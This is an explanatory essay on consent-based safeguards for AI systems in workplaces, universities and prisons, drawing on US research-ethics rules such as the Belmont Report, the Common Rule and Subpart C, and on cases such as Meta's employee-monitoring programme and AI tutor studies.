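# Consent-based safeguards for AI when users cannot practically refuse the system

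## What does it mean to say that a user cannot refuse an AI system?

Many protections around AI systems rest on consent. A person learns what a system will do, agrees or declines, and can often change their mind later. These protections assume that the person can decline, which is often doubtful in workplaces, schools and prisons. Koustuv Saha, who studies workplace technology at the University of Illinois, gives an example in a 2026 newspaper column. A supervisor asks an employee whether they would like to try a new AI tool that monitors stress and wellbeing, and adds that it is completely optional. The offer contains no threat, and the supervisor may mean it kindly. But if the same supervisor writes the employee's performance review, Saha thinks most employees would not feel free to say no.

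The supervisor might not hold a refusal against the employee, but the employee can only find that out by refusing, and a cautious person with a performance review coming up will not take that risk.

### What consent is for

When a person consents to something that would otherwise wrong them, their agreement makes it permissible. For example, a surgeon who cuts a patient without consent usually commits assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven reasons for requiring consent in medicine, and at least three of them apply to AI. First, people tend to know their own interests better than a professional does and to care about them more, so a veto protects them. Second, some decisions belong to the person concerned even if that person decides badly (the argument from autonomy). Third, nobody should live under someone else's arbitrary control, an idea philosophers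 call non-domination.

The non-domination rationale fits the employee's case best. A stress monitor may do little harm in itself, but it may give more power over the employee to people who already control their pay and prospects. The encyclopedia entry raises the difficulty that this rationale does not explain why consent is still needed where close monitoring of the powerful already stops them from acting arbitrarily. This also suggests that outside supervision could provide some of the same protection in institutions where consent is weak.

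Agreement counts as consent only if it is informed, competent and voluntary. A person is informed if they have received the relevant facts and, on most accounts, understood them. They are competent, or have capacity, if they can weigh those facts and decide, which an unconscious patient cannot do. Their agreement is voluntary if it is free of improper pressure. Attempts to improve consent to software often focus on information, through shorter notices and clearer screens. Information is a real problem because, as Saha points out, a worker clicks "yes" once and the system then gathers signals all day and draws inferences that the worker could not have foreseen. But even the best notice would not reduce the supervisor's power over the review, so the main problem with the "optional" tool is voluntariness.

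Coercion means getting agreement through an open or implied threat of harm, such as "use the tool or lose your bonus". Undue influence means getting agreement through an excessive reward, authority or other improper pressure short of a threat. Both definitions adapt those in *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics from what is now the US Department of Health and Human Services. Philosophers still dispute how much pressure it takes to void an agreement.

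Neither term fits the employee's case well. The request comes from someone in authority, but the supervisor may not be pressuring anyone. The pressure comes from the arrangement itself, and it can exist even when every manager means well. Institutional compulsion occurs when the institution that deploys a system also controls something the user cannot do without, such as pay, a degree or phone calls home.

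Institutional compulsion also changes the effect of a default setting. An opt-in system applies only to people who agree to it, while an opt-out system applies to everyone who doesn't object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of opt-out policies in medicine rely on the assumption that opting out remains easy. In an office, opting out may require filling in a form, having a conversation and giving a reason. Opt-in is gentler because reluctant employees can do nothing, but doing nothing is also fairly conspicuous if eleven people in a team of twelve have signed up.

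### Forbidden, penalised and nominal refusal

People say "I had no choice" about three different situations, and the remedies for them differ.

Sometimes the deployer forbids refusal. In April 2026 Meta announced a programme that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots to train AI models on ordinary computer work. TechTarget reported that employees in the United States could not opt out on company devices. Meta said it would not use the data in performance evaluations, which gave employees one less reason to fear the programme but still no way to decline it. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, which fell well short of letting them refuse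 it. The company suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. It indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

In other cases, employees can decline to use AI but are penalized for it. The language-learning company Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would assess employees on their use of AI, then dropped the measure about a year later, after some of them asked whether it wanted AI for AI's sake. *I'm not going to force you* (Munis, 2026) compares this with the marketing software firm Omnisend, which offered raises of 2% to 4% to employees it considered outstanding AI users. An Omnisend employee who abstains keeps the same salary but falls behind colleagues who get the raise, so whether abstainers are penalized depends on the baseline. Other employers require staff to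 use a set number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Such a quota comes close to forbidding refusal outright.

Refusal can also be nominal, meaning that the rules allow it without penalty but the user fears one anyway or does not know that the option exists. The "optional" wellbeing tool is an example. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) presented 15 people, in six small discussion groups, with a hypothetical tool that managers encouraged but did not require. Several participants still described consent at work as tacit or expected. One saw no clear way to refuse on the consent screen, whose designers seemed to assume that an unwilling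 person would just close the window.

Nominal refusal is the hardest of these situations to contest. Meta's employees could petition against a rule, but an employee who says yes out of unspoken fear has nothing so concrete to challenge, and the employer can cite the sign-up rate as proof that people wanted the tool. For the same reason, calling a revived Meta programme "optional" would not by itself enable employees to refuse it.

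### Four questions about refusing

A practical refusal is one that a person can make at a cost they could reasonably be expected to bear. Four questions help to tell it from a nominal one:

1. What does refusing cost, in marks, money, standing or contact with other people?
2. Is there a comparable alternative, meaning another way to get the same credit, pay or service, with similar time and effort and no penalty?
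3. Does the person in authority learn who refused?
4. Can the user withdraw later, and what then happens to the data already collected?

How much a user loses by refusing an AI system can depend on who learns of the refusal and what alternative is available. A lecturer who never hears that a student refused cannot hold it against the student, so keeping refusals secret can reduce the loss. A good alternative to the system can also reduce it.

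Suppose a course gives a tenth of its marks for weekly sessions with an AI tutor that stores every conversation. If those marks are available nowhere else, a student who refuses loses a tenth of the grade, so the student will probably log in. A written exercise for the same marks would give the student a real alternative if it took about as long as the sessions, and HHS recommends the same approach to researchers who reward students for taking part in studies. If the exercise took three times as long, refusing would still carry a penalty. Someone other than the lecturer could record who chose which option. The course would also need a rule that lets students who withdraw mid-term keep the marks they have earned, and another on deleting their stored conversations. None of these measures is expensive, and they may make refusal practical by next term without any change to the software.

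The employee from the opening case is in a worse position. There is no stated penalty for refusing, but the employee's fear of a bad review is itself a reason to doubt that the choice is free, even if the fear is unfounded. An alternative is conceivable, such as a counselling service that collects no data, but the supervisor has not offered one. The most serious problem is visibility, because the employee has to refuse the supervisor face to face. A participant in the discussions that Chowdhary and colleagues ran compared raising doubts with a manager to outing oneself. Another would not explain certain objections because the explanation would reveal that they were autistic. A software developer disagreed, arguing that an offer to the whole staff would be fine and that only singling out an individual was coercive. That seems half right, because a general offer spares employees from refusing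 in person but does not stop a manager from looking up who joined. Withdrawing raises further problems. Participants complained that software asks for consent at the start and never returns to it, and an employee who leaves the scheme after three months may attract more attention than one who never joined.

However, workers can sometimes refuse in practice. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a worker who labels distressing mental-health material for AI training and may turn down a session that is too hard to bear. The company then assigns an easier one, so the worker has a comparable alternative at every session.

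Prisoners have little practical ability to refuse. *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 formerly incarcerated people and five relatives about the tablets and kiosks in prisons around Puget Sound, in the north-western United States. The sample is small and regional, but the interviewees described a system in which anyone who wants a phone call, an email or music must accept the surveillance that comes with it, without being asked. Prisoners who refuse therefore lose contact with family. One participant called the system "the only option", and another said a message cost 50 cents, against prison wages of roughly 20 cents an hour. People who pay more than two hours' wages to send a message presumably lack a comparable alternative. It hardly matters whether staff learn who refused, since they review the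 messages and a person who refuses sends none. Prisoners who accept at first and withdraw later lose the same contact.

### Who operates the system, and who answers for it

"User" can mean the person who has to operate an AI system or the person whom it monitors or assesses, and these are not always the same person. An operator can often refuse quietly. More than a third of employees in a global survey by the software company WalkMe, which Munis cites, had skipped AI on some tasks, without needing permission, because it would interrupt or slow their work.

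People assessed by an AI system they do not use cannot refuse it by declining to use it. In British call centres, software listens to agents' calls and scores them without the agents ever operating it. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of the people they surveyed in telecoms and finance call centres faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates a speaker's emotional tone. Union representatives told them that the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Agents cannot see the scoring criteria, so they cannot confidently adjust their behaviour to meet them. Their only way to avoid being scored is to leave or turn down the job.

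The same person can both use a system and be subject to it. Prisoners use the phone to make calls, and an AI system called Verus has monitored those calls in correctional facilities in eight US states, as Eiger and colleagues note. It also monitors the relative on the other end, who is not in custody. Other people are connected to a system only because their data helped train it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the chance. One interviewee felt well informed when agreeing but later found no way to withdraw consent in certain contexts.

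The deployer is the employer, school, prison or other institution that puts a system to use, and the developer is the company that builds the model or product. In US prisons, two companies, ViaPath and Securus, supply more than 80% of the communication technology by one estimate, while prison officials set and enforce the policies on its use. Meta was both developer and deployer. Each role controls a different part of a user's ability to refuse. A developer can put a clear "no" option on the consent screen and make deletion work, but it cannot promise that a supervisor will not mind a refusal, and only the deployer can offer another route to the same marks or pay. The developer also decides what the deployer can see. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* describes dashboards that track the adoption of AI tools across teams, and in a team of four, a low figure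 makes it easy to guess who is not using them.

### Why this bears on AI safety

Some safeguards against harmful AI, such as notices that AI is in use, settings that switch it off and consent forms that list the risks, protect people only if they can act on them. Suppose the scoring software in a call centre misreads an accent, as agents there fear. Telling an agent that AI is scoring the call does nothing about the error, because the agent cannot take the call without being scored. A safeguard that relies on refusal gives no protection when the user cannot refuse. Protection then has to come from safeguards that do not depend on the user's response, such as a non-waivable rule, which is a limit or duty that applies whatever the user has agreed to.

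Companies and employers also learn from refusal. When Duolingo declared itself "AI-first", long-time customers commented that they were deleting the app, and the chief executive admitted to being surprised. People who cannot leave give weaker or false signals. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. An employer who believes them will conclude that the system works well and will have little reason to look for its faults.

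## How does research ethics protect students and employees from undue influence?

Long before employers had AI tools to offer, university researchers had to deal with nominally optional requests that people may find hard to refuse. Psychologists can most easily recruit students from their own lectures, but those students know that the psychologist will mark their exams. US research ethics has worked on this problem since the 1970s. Most of its remedies are inexpensive, and they mainly change who asks for consent and who learns the answer.

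### Pressure from people in authority

The National Research Act of 1974 created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men without effective treatment for syphilis. The Belmont Report says that unjustifiable pressure usually occurs when someone in authority, especially someone who can impose sanctions, urges a person to do something. The commission saw a continuum between persuasion and undue influence and thought it impossible to say exactly where one ends and the other begins. A reward that is acceptable for most people may also unduly influence someone who is especially vulnerable.

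The commission therefore had no test for telling free agreement from pressured agreement. The rules that followed largely avoid the need for one by regulating how researchers ask for consent.

The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, were adopted by HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies in 1991 and revised in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human beings, must approve a study before it starts. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, researchers may seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider it and that minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence (45 CFR 46.116). Researchers must tell people that they can refuse or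 stop at any time without a penalty or the loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must include additional safeguards for them (46.111(b)).

The regulation's examples of vulnerable people include children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people, but not students or employees. HHS has separate rules for research on prisoners and children, but none for students or employees. Universities have filled the gap with their own guidance. Iowa State University's *Vulnerable Populations* (2022) treats students and employees as "subordinates" and extends the idea to parents at a preschool and clients of a food bank, who may also fear losing a service they need.

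The Common Rule includes protections that do not depend on consent. A consent form cannot make people waive their legal rights or release the university from liability for negligence. The IRB must find the risks reasonable, whether or not anyone would accept them. At least one IRB member must come from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest may take part in the review except to provide information.

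The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised October 2024) covers medical research internationally. It calls for particular caution when a potential participant depends on the person seeking consent or may agree under duress. In that case, a qualified person outside the relationship must seek consent instead. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise undue influence but does not require them to have someone else seek consent.

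### Extra credit, subject pools and careers

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, provides more detailed US advice. Its guidance is non-binding and predates the revised Common Rule, but OHRP says it still reflects the office's general thinking.

The Belmont Report limits coercion to overt threats, while OHRP's definition also includes implicit ones. Both definitions require one person to threaten another intentionally, so a student's unfounded fear of a bad grade is not coercion. Most difficult cases in universities and offices therefore fall under undue influence.

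OHRP's main example is a researcher who promises psychology students extra credit for joining a study. If the students have no other way to earn extra credit, the researcher is unduly influencing them. The remedy is to offer a comparable alternative outside research, and the researcher has to tell students about it. The University of Virginia's *Students and Employees* suggests writing a brief paper or attending a series of research talks by faculty. The same remedy applies if a course requires students to take part in research, and some schools have since copied it in their rules on AI.

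Many psychology departments also run subject pools, lists of students who are willing in principle to take part in studies. OHRP does not count signing up as consent, because the students do not yet know what the studies will involve. They must consent to each study (unless an IRB waives consent) and can decline any without penalty. By the same reasoning, an employee who accepts a general policy on "AI tools" at hiring has not consented to a stress monitor that the employer buys two years later.

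OHRP considers the issues essentially the same for employees as for students. It is concerned that a decision about taking part could affect performance evaluations or promotion, "even if it is only the employee's perception that this is the case". This concern applies to the employee in Saha's example. A sincere promise from the supervisor may not help much, so a more convincing safeguard is to keep the supervisor from ever learning what the employee decided.

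### What each safeguard blocks

When a neutral third party recruits participants, people don't have to refuse their teacher or manager in person. Montclair State University's *Coercion and Undue Influence* (2014) describes a procedure in which the instructor leaves the room and someone with no connection to the class explains the study and collects the forms. Iowa State adds that this person should give every student a form and collect all the forms at the same time, so that the class can't tell who agreed by watching who walks to the front.

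Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* recommends using a recruiter who does not supervise the employees. It also recommends inviting a broad group rather than the researcher's own direct reports, or posting a notice and letting interested people get in touch first.

Even with a neutral recruiter, the lecturer could read the list of participants afterwards. The second safeguard, blinding, hides that list until grades are final, so the lecturer cannot punish refusal or reward agreement. Blinding reduces fear only if students know about it, so Montclair State wants the consent form to mention it. Blinding also fails easily in small groups, where an age and a job title may identify someone.

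Blinding is harder to arrange for employees than for students because a job, unlike a course, usually has no fixed end date. A lecturer loses most of their power over a student once they have submitted the grades, though Iowa State points out that students also worry about letters of recommendation. A manager who learns in January who declined a study last spring will write another review in the autumn, so employees' names probably have to stay hidden permanently.

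The rule against penalties covers harms that the institution itself imposes. Montclair State applies it in both directions, so an employee's decision may neither help nor harm their evaluation. This also rules out rewarding people for volunteering, which many managers who would never punish a refusal would happily do. On its own, the rule is only a promise, and it is most credible when managers don't know who volunteered and who refused.

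Being able to withdraw protects people who find out later what they have agreed to. Iowa State suggests letting students withdraw at the end of the semester, when they have seen the coursework researchers want to use. OHRP recommends paying participants in instalments during long studies, for example after every two of twelve sessions, because people may stay against their will if they receive nothing until the end. OHRP also considers it a good idea to reconfirm consent from time to time. Participants in Chowdhary and colleagues' discussions found this lacking in software.

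### Testing an AI tutor on 120 students

Suppose a lecturer wants to know whether an AI tutor improves exam results in a course with 120 students. In the first plan, the lecturer describes the study at the start of a class, passes round a sign-up sheet and offers volunteers 5% extra credit, awarded at the end of term. Only volunteers get the tutor. The lecturer reads the transcripts every week to see how the study is going.

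The plan is bad in almost every respect, even though nobody has threatened anyone. Students have to sign, or visibly not sign, in front of the person who grades them. Taking part is the only way to earn the extra credit, which could raise a student's mark by a whole grade. A volunteer who wants to quit by week six must carry on or lose all of the credit. The lecturer can also see from the transcripts exactly who is confused about what, shortly before the exam.

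Montclair State would first ask why the lecturer cannot recruit another instructor's students. Recruiting from a colleague's parallel course would avoid most of these problems, but this example assumes that no colleague teaches one.

The lecturer then needs to separate the study from the course. Lectures, homework and exams stay the same for everyone. Consent covers early access to the tutor and the use of marks and transcripts for research. While the lecturer is out of the room, a colleague from another department presents the study, gives each of the 120 students a form with "yes" and "no" boxes, and collects every form. The form explains that the lecturer will not see the answers. Under the Common Rule, it must also say whether researchers might reuse the transcripts in other studies after removing the names.

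The study still needs a comparison group. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes one way to get one, in a mathematics course with 308 students. All 155 students who consented received an AI tutor, but the researchers randomly assigned 77 to have it after the first midterm and 78 after the second. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a later paper on what appears to be the same course, adds that homework and exams followed standard procedures and that nobody withdrew from the study.

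The lecturer could copy this design and also give students who declined access to the tutor on the later date. If 60 of the 120 students agree, 30 get the tutor early and the other 90 get it later. A lecturer who sees a student using the tutor early will know that student agreed, but won't be able to tell which of the other 90 refused. The colleague should still keep the access list, in case the lecturer favours known volunteers. Students who decline give up an even chance of getting the tutor a few weeks earlier. That loss seems bearable, especially since nobody yet knows whether the tutor helps.

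*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of an AI tutor in a required course at Arizona State University, describes a good way to offer extra credit. Students earned 1% for completing a survey at the end of the semester, whether or not they consented to the research. Because consenting earned no reward, nobody had to judge whether an alternative assignment, such as an essay, took as long as the study. The researchers also asked for consent twice, once before students used the tutor and once after the survey. Asking again lets a student who regrets what they typed in week four keep it out of the study.

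Even if the colleague removes the names, the lecturer could still identify students by matching their exam marks to the gradebook. To prevent this, the colleague would have to run the analysis and give the lecturer only the group results. This is inconvenient, but it would keep the names hidden even when a student later asks for a reference.

### Where the protection stops

The lecturer may not legally need to do any of this. The Common Rule exempts research on normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings if the practices are unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content or the assessment of their teachers. Exempt research need not meet the consent requirements or include the additional safeguards.

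*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a study that a university approved under this exemption. In a large economics course, teaching assistants used an AI tool to write feedback on essays. Students and assistants could opt out of having the instructors share their data with the researchers, but the assistants still had to use the tool and the students still received the feedback. Nobody opted out. In the mathematics course, where students had to opt in, about half did not. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some of the mathematics students probably just ignored the invitation and the economics students had little to gain by objecting. Still, the lack of opt-outs in the economics course is weak evidence that everyone approved.

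Other classroom studies also ask for consent only to the research, not to the classroom activity itself. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), all students received the teaching, and consent covered only the research use of their data. The high-school students in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) had to do the activity as winter-break homework but could refuse to share the results. This is a sensible way to protect students who object to being studied, but it doesn't protect those who object to the AI.

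An AI tutor's eligibility for the exemption depends partly on whether it is likely to harm learning, and the evidence varies with the tutor's design. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The students' scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier major studies, in which students did worse with generic chatbots or centrally designed tools. An IRB therefore shouldn't exempt an off-the-shelf chatbot on the basis of this trial.

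An IRB can waive consent even for research that is not exempt. Among other conditions, the study must involve no more than minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver and not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Minimal risk means risk no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. That baseline could shift as AI spreads. The Arizona State researchers argue that their tutor is not really a new exposure, because students already use commercial chatbots for coursework. That is reasonable for a tutor, but an employer could make the same argument about monitoring software once most offices have it.

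The largest gap is the rules' scope. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that installs a stress monitor to manage its staff is usually not doing research in this sense, and even if it were, the rule would not normally cover a study it funded itself. A university team with a federal grant to study the same monitor in the same office would generally have to minimise the supervisor's influence on recruitment, while a supervisor acting for the company can ask employees directly to accept the monitor.

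The Belmont commission distinguished research from practice, which it left out of review and defined as interventions designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. A doctor treating a patient is at least supposed to act in the patient's interest. Software that scores call-centre agents for their employer does not fit this definition, so the commission's reason for leaving practice out of review does not apply to it. The commission also thought that radically new medical procedures should undergo formal research early to establish whether they are safe and effective. It expressly made no decision about social experiments and left them to a successor body.

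## Why does research in prisons require more than consent?

The safeguards for students and employees mostly work by limiting one person's power over another. A prison controls food, medical care, earnings and visits all at once, so hiding the list of participants from one official removes little of the pressure to take part. Even a small payment or an appointment with a good doctor may be hard to turn down. The main US rules therefore never treat a prisoner's consent to research as sufficient, though they normally require it.

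### From Nuremberg to Holmesburg

In 1947, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners set out ten principles, now called *The Nuremberg Code*. The code makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires people to be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". This requirement covers a person's circumstances as well as their state of mind, so a prisoner could understand an experiment and want to join it, but still not meet the requirement because they are in prison.

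The code did not expressly forbid research on ordinary convicts, and the United States kept using them as subjects long after most other countries had stopped. Some prisoners received large rewards for taking part. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* cites early twentieth-century experiments on pellagra, a vitamin-deficiency disease, at a Mississippi prison farm where volunteers earned early parole. During the Second World War, many prisoners volunteered for tests of malaria drugs. The public admired them so much for it that the American Medical Association objected to giving people convicted of particularly serious crimes the privilege of volunteering.

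After Congress tightened the rules for drug testing in 1962, companies needed healthy volunteers for phase 1 trials, which give a new drug to humans for the first time. Fourteen companies tested 71 substances on nearly 3,600 prisoners in 1975. These figures come from *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which later wrote the Belmont Report.

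Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia is the best-known example. From the early 1950s until 1974, Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested substances on prisoners there for companies and government agencies. The substances ranged from cosmetics to dioxin, a toxic contaminant of herbicides. Prisoners signed forms and earned far more than prison jobs paid, but many later said that nobody had told them what the substances were. Telling them would have solved only part of the problem, because they would still have had almost no other way to earn that much money.

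### What the commission decided in 1976

Members of the commission visited four prisons and interviewed prisoners, including some who had stayed out of research. At the state prison in Jackson, Michigan, two drug companies had built their own research facilities, and about 800 of the 5,200 prisoners were in the subject pool. The conditions for consent there looked respectable on paper. Research staff approached only prisoners who had asked about the programme, pay was comparable to that in prison industries, and participants could leave a study at any time.

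The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects concluded that prisons lacked the conditions needed for participation in research to be sufficiently voluntary, even though nearly all the prisoners then taking part believed they were doing so voluntarily and wanted the research to continue.

The commission admitted that respect for prisoners could be a reason to let them take part in research, since respecting people usually means letting them act on their own choices. But it thought that some people regularly do things they would avoid if they were "stronger or in better circumstances", and that respecting them means protecting them from whatever drives those choices. This reasoning can be criticized as paternalistic, because the commission was overruling what prisoners told it about their own decisions.

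Its argument from justice is less open to that charge. The commission thought that the risks of research might be small compared with those of many jobs. It objected to researchers placing those risks on prisoners because they were captive and easy to reach, and that objection applies even if every prisoner agrees freely. But the evidence complicated this argument, because participants tended to be white and better educated, even in prisons where most inmates were not white. This could mean that researchers were not exploiting minorities, or that minorities were missing out on something prisoners valued.

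Pay was also hard to set, because high pay would unduly influence prisoners who had few other ways to earn, while low pay would let companies profit from a captive workforce. One suggestion was to charge the company the full rate paid outside prison but give the participant only the prison rate. The difference could go into a fund that prisoners helped to manage, or be held for the participant until release.

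The commission wanted compelling reasons for using prisoners in research that offered them no health benefit. The prison would also have to meet 17 standards of living, including working showers, adequate medical facilities and a chance to earn comparable pay outside the study. In effect, prisoners had to have a tolerable life without the study before researchers could ask them to join it.

### What Subpart C requires

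In 1978 the department that is now HHS issued special rules for research on prisoners, known as Subpart C of 45 CFR 46. The rules left out the 17 living standards and relied mainly on limits to the research itself. In October 2024, HHS's *Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2024) made six amendments to Subpart C to match the revised Common Rule and described none of them as substantive.

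Under the current text, which HHS publishes, non-exempt research that the department conducts or supports may involve prisoners only if it falls into a permitted category:

- **Incarceration and crime:** studies of their causes, effects and processes, with no more than minimal risk and inconvenience.
- **Prisons and prisoners:** studies of prisons as institutions or of prisoners as incarcerated people, under the same limit.
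- **Conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class:** for example, hepatitis or addiction. The risk may be higher, but the HHS secretary must first consult experts and publish a notice.
- **Practices likely to improve participants' own health or wellbeing:** the secretary must also consult experts if some prisoners will be in a control group that may not benefit.

A 2003 waiver also allows some low-risk studies of how common a disease is or what makes people more likely to get it. A Holmesburg-style test of a face cream fits none of these categories, so prisoners' willingness to join would not make it permissible.

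An IRB must then review the study and make seven findings:

1. The study belongs to a permitted category.
2. The advantages of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, are not so large that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks in the "limited choice environment" of the prison.
3. The risks are in line with those that volunteers outside prison would accept.
4. Selection is fair, and neither the authorities nor other prisoners can interfere with it arbitrarily.
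5. Prisoners can understand the language in which researchers present the information.
6. Parole boards will not take participation into account, and prisoners know this in advance.
7. If participants may need care after the study, researchers have arranged it in a way that allows for different sentence lengths.

Consent is still required because Subpart C adds to the Common Rule rather than replacing it. But most of these findings concern matters that a prisoner's consent cannot settle. Even when an IRB waives consent, as it may for certain prison research, HHS says in its guidance that researchers must still tell prisoners, where relevant, that taking part will not affect parole.

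For the finding on risk, an IRB considers whether a free person would agree to take part, rather than whether this prisoner did. A 1968 study described in *Stakeholder-engaged research* suggests why the two can differ. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals were more reluctant than prisoners to join studies involving pathogens or toxins. Prisoners said that taking part gave them a protected standing in the prison and contact with doctors who cared about them. An IRB that looked only at how many prisoners volunteered could conclude that they tolerated the risk, when they may have been seeking safety or kindness.

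Subpart C also defines minimal risk by comparison with the daily lives of "healthy persons", which HHS takes to mean people who are not prisoners. Researchers therefore cannot classify a risk as minimal just because prisoners already face violence or poor medical care. The general Common Rule definition does not specify whose daily life to use for the comparison.

The review board must also meet special membership rules. A majority of its non-prisoner members must have no association with the prison apart from serving on the board. At least one member must be a prisoner or a prisoner representative with suitable background and experience. HHS recommends someone who knows prison conditions from the prisoner's perspective. An HHS advisory subcommittee suggested former prisoners, prisoners' relatives and people who provide services to prisoners, but worried that other board members might sideline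 a representative who was too unlike themselves. The other members can also outvote a single representative, which matters to anyone who would copy these boards for AI.

Suppose HHS funded a trial of the AI tutor from the earlier university example in a prison classroom. The exemption for ordinary educational research would not apply, because the study would be aimed at prisoners. If participants used the tutor on a tablet for an hour a day, that hour might matter far more to a prisoner than to a university student. The IRB would have to ask whether the offer of tablet time impaired prisoners' judgement about taking part, and the researchers could reduce the problem by giving the same tablet time to prisoners who declined. Guards could not hand out places in the study as rewards. The researchers would also need adequate assurance that the parole board would not count participation as a sign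 of good behaviour.

### The proposal to weigh risk against benefit

The Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the US government, reviewed these rules in 2006 and objected to their fixed categories. Its report, *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), explains that the rules start from the position that no research should occur. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) cannot approve a study that doesn't fit an exception, even if the study seems beneficial and appropriate.

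The committee proposed weighing each study's risks against its benefits instead. It preferred the model of HHS's rules for research on children, which become stricter as the risk rises and the prospect of direct benefit falls. A minimal-risk study needs little beyond the usual safeguards. A riskier study that may help the child is acceptable if the benefit justifies the risk. If the study offers the child no direct benefit, its risk may be only slightly above minimal, and it must be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. The HHS secretary can approve exceptional studies outside these rules after consulting experts and the public.

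This approach would not have made a prisoner's consent decisive. The Institute of Medicine wanted a limit where the risk so outweighs the benefit that people presumably would not agree if their choice were completely voluntary. Both the categories and the weighing of risk against benefit therefore rely on someone other than the prisoner to judge the study. The categories are cruder but harder for an ambitious researcher to argue around. Weighing would allow more useful studies but depend more on the quality of the IRB.

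HHS did not adopt the change, and the 2024 amendments kept the categories from 1978. The committee's complaint about coverage also remains relevant. When it reported, only HHS, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration had adopted Subpart C, and most research involving prisoners fell outside it. The Federal Bureau of Prisons had its own rules, which banned cosmetic research and medical trials without a therapeutic purpose, but the Bureau held less than 10% of US prisoners.

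### Do prisoners feel coerced?

Edens, Epstein and colleagues (2011), in *Voluntary Consent in Correctional Settings*, surveyed more than 600 people in prisons and community corrections in Texas and Florida about a hypothetical study. On average, respondents reported relatively little coercive influence on their ability to decide whether to take part.

Paul Christopher, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and colleagues interviewed 55 prisoners who had joined trials on subjects such as addiction, depression and HIV risk. *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns* (Evans, 2017) reports that none felt coerced into a study, and 43 specifically said there was no coercion. Yet 46 said they had enrolled because they had few alternatives in prison or were dissatisfied with the treatment it offered.

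In *Coercion and informed consent in research involving prisoners*, Moser, Arndt and colleagues (2004) compared 30 mentally ill prisoners with 30 healthy controls. All but one of the prisoners had adequate capacity to consent to a hypothetical drug trial. Their main reasons for joining research included relieving boredom, helping society, and appearing cooperative in the hope of better treatment. Moser and colleagues concluded that prison may have influenced the decision without coercing anyone, and suggested that prisoners might have become "an overprotected population".

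That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The commission already knew in 1976 that participants considered themselves volunteers, and it based its rules on their circumstances. The trials in Christopher's study had also passed review by university and prison IRBs and by OHRP, and researchers had told many participants, some of them repeatedly, that they could decline without harm. The absence of coercion may partly show that the protections work. People who had refused were missing from the sample, as co-author Charles Lidz acknowledges in The Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?*

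Christopher's interviews did reveal unexpected pressure against taking part. Sixteen participants had overheard correctional officers disparaging the study, and 17 said that relatives, friends or other prisoners had discouraged them. Sixteen described ways taking part might breach their privacy. For example, some prisons called people over the loudspeaker to collect study medication. Prisoners may therefore fear that officers will learn they agreed, as well as that they refused, so both answers have to be kept secret.

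Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues (2011), in *Do research intermediaries reduce perceived coercion to enter research trials*, randomly assigned 84 drug court clients to go through the usual consent process with or without first meeting privately with an intermediary. Those who met the intermediary worried less that their participation might affect how clinical and court staff saw them. The clients were not prisoners and the result is preliminary, but it suggests that adding a neutral person to the consent process can ease this fear.

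### Does protection shut prisoners out of useful trials?

In 1980, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials regardless of who pays for them, adopted rules much like Subpart C. Before the rules took effect, a group of prisoners sued, claiming a right to take part in medical research. The FDA decided that too few prisoners were involved to justify the cost of a defence. It suspended the rules indefinitely and later removed them, so private drug trials in state prisons fell under its general rules, without the additional protections of Subpart C.

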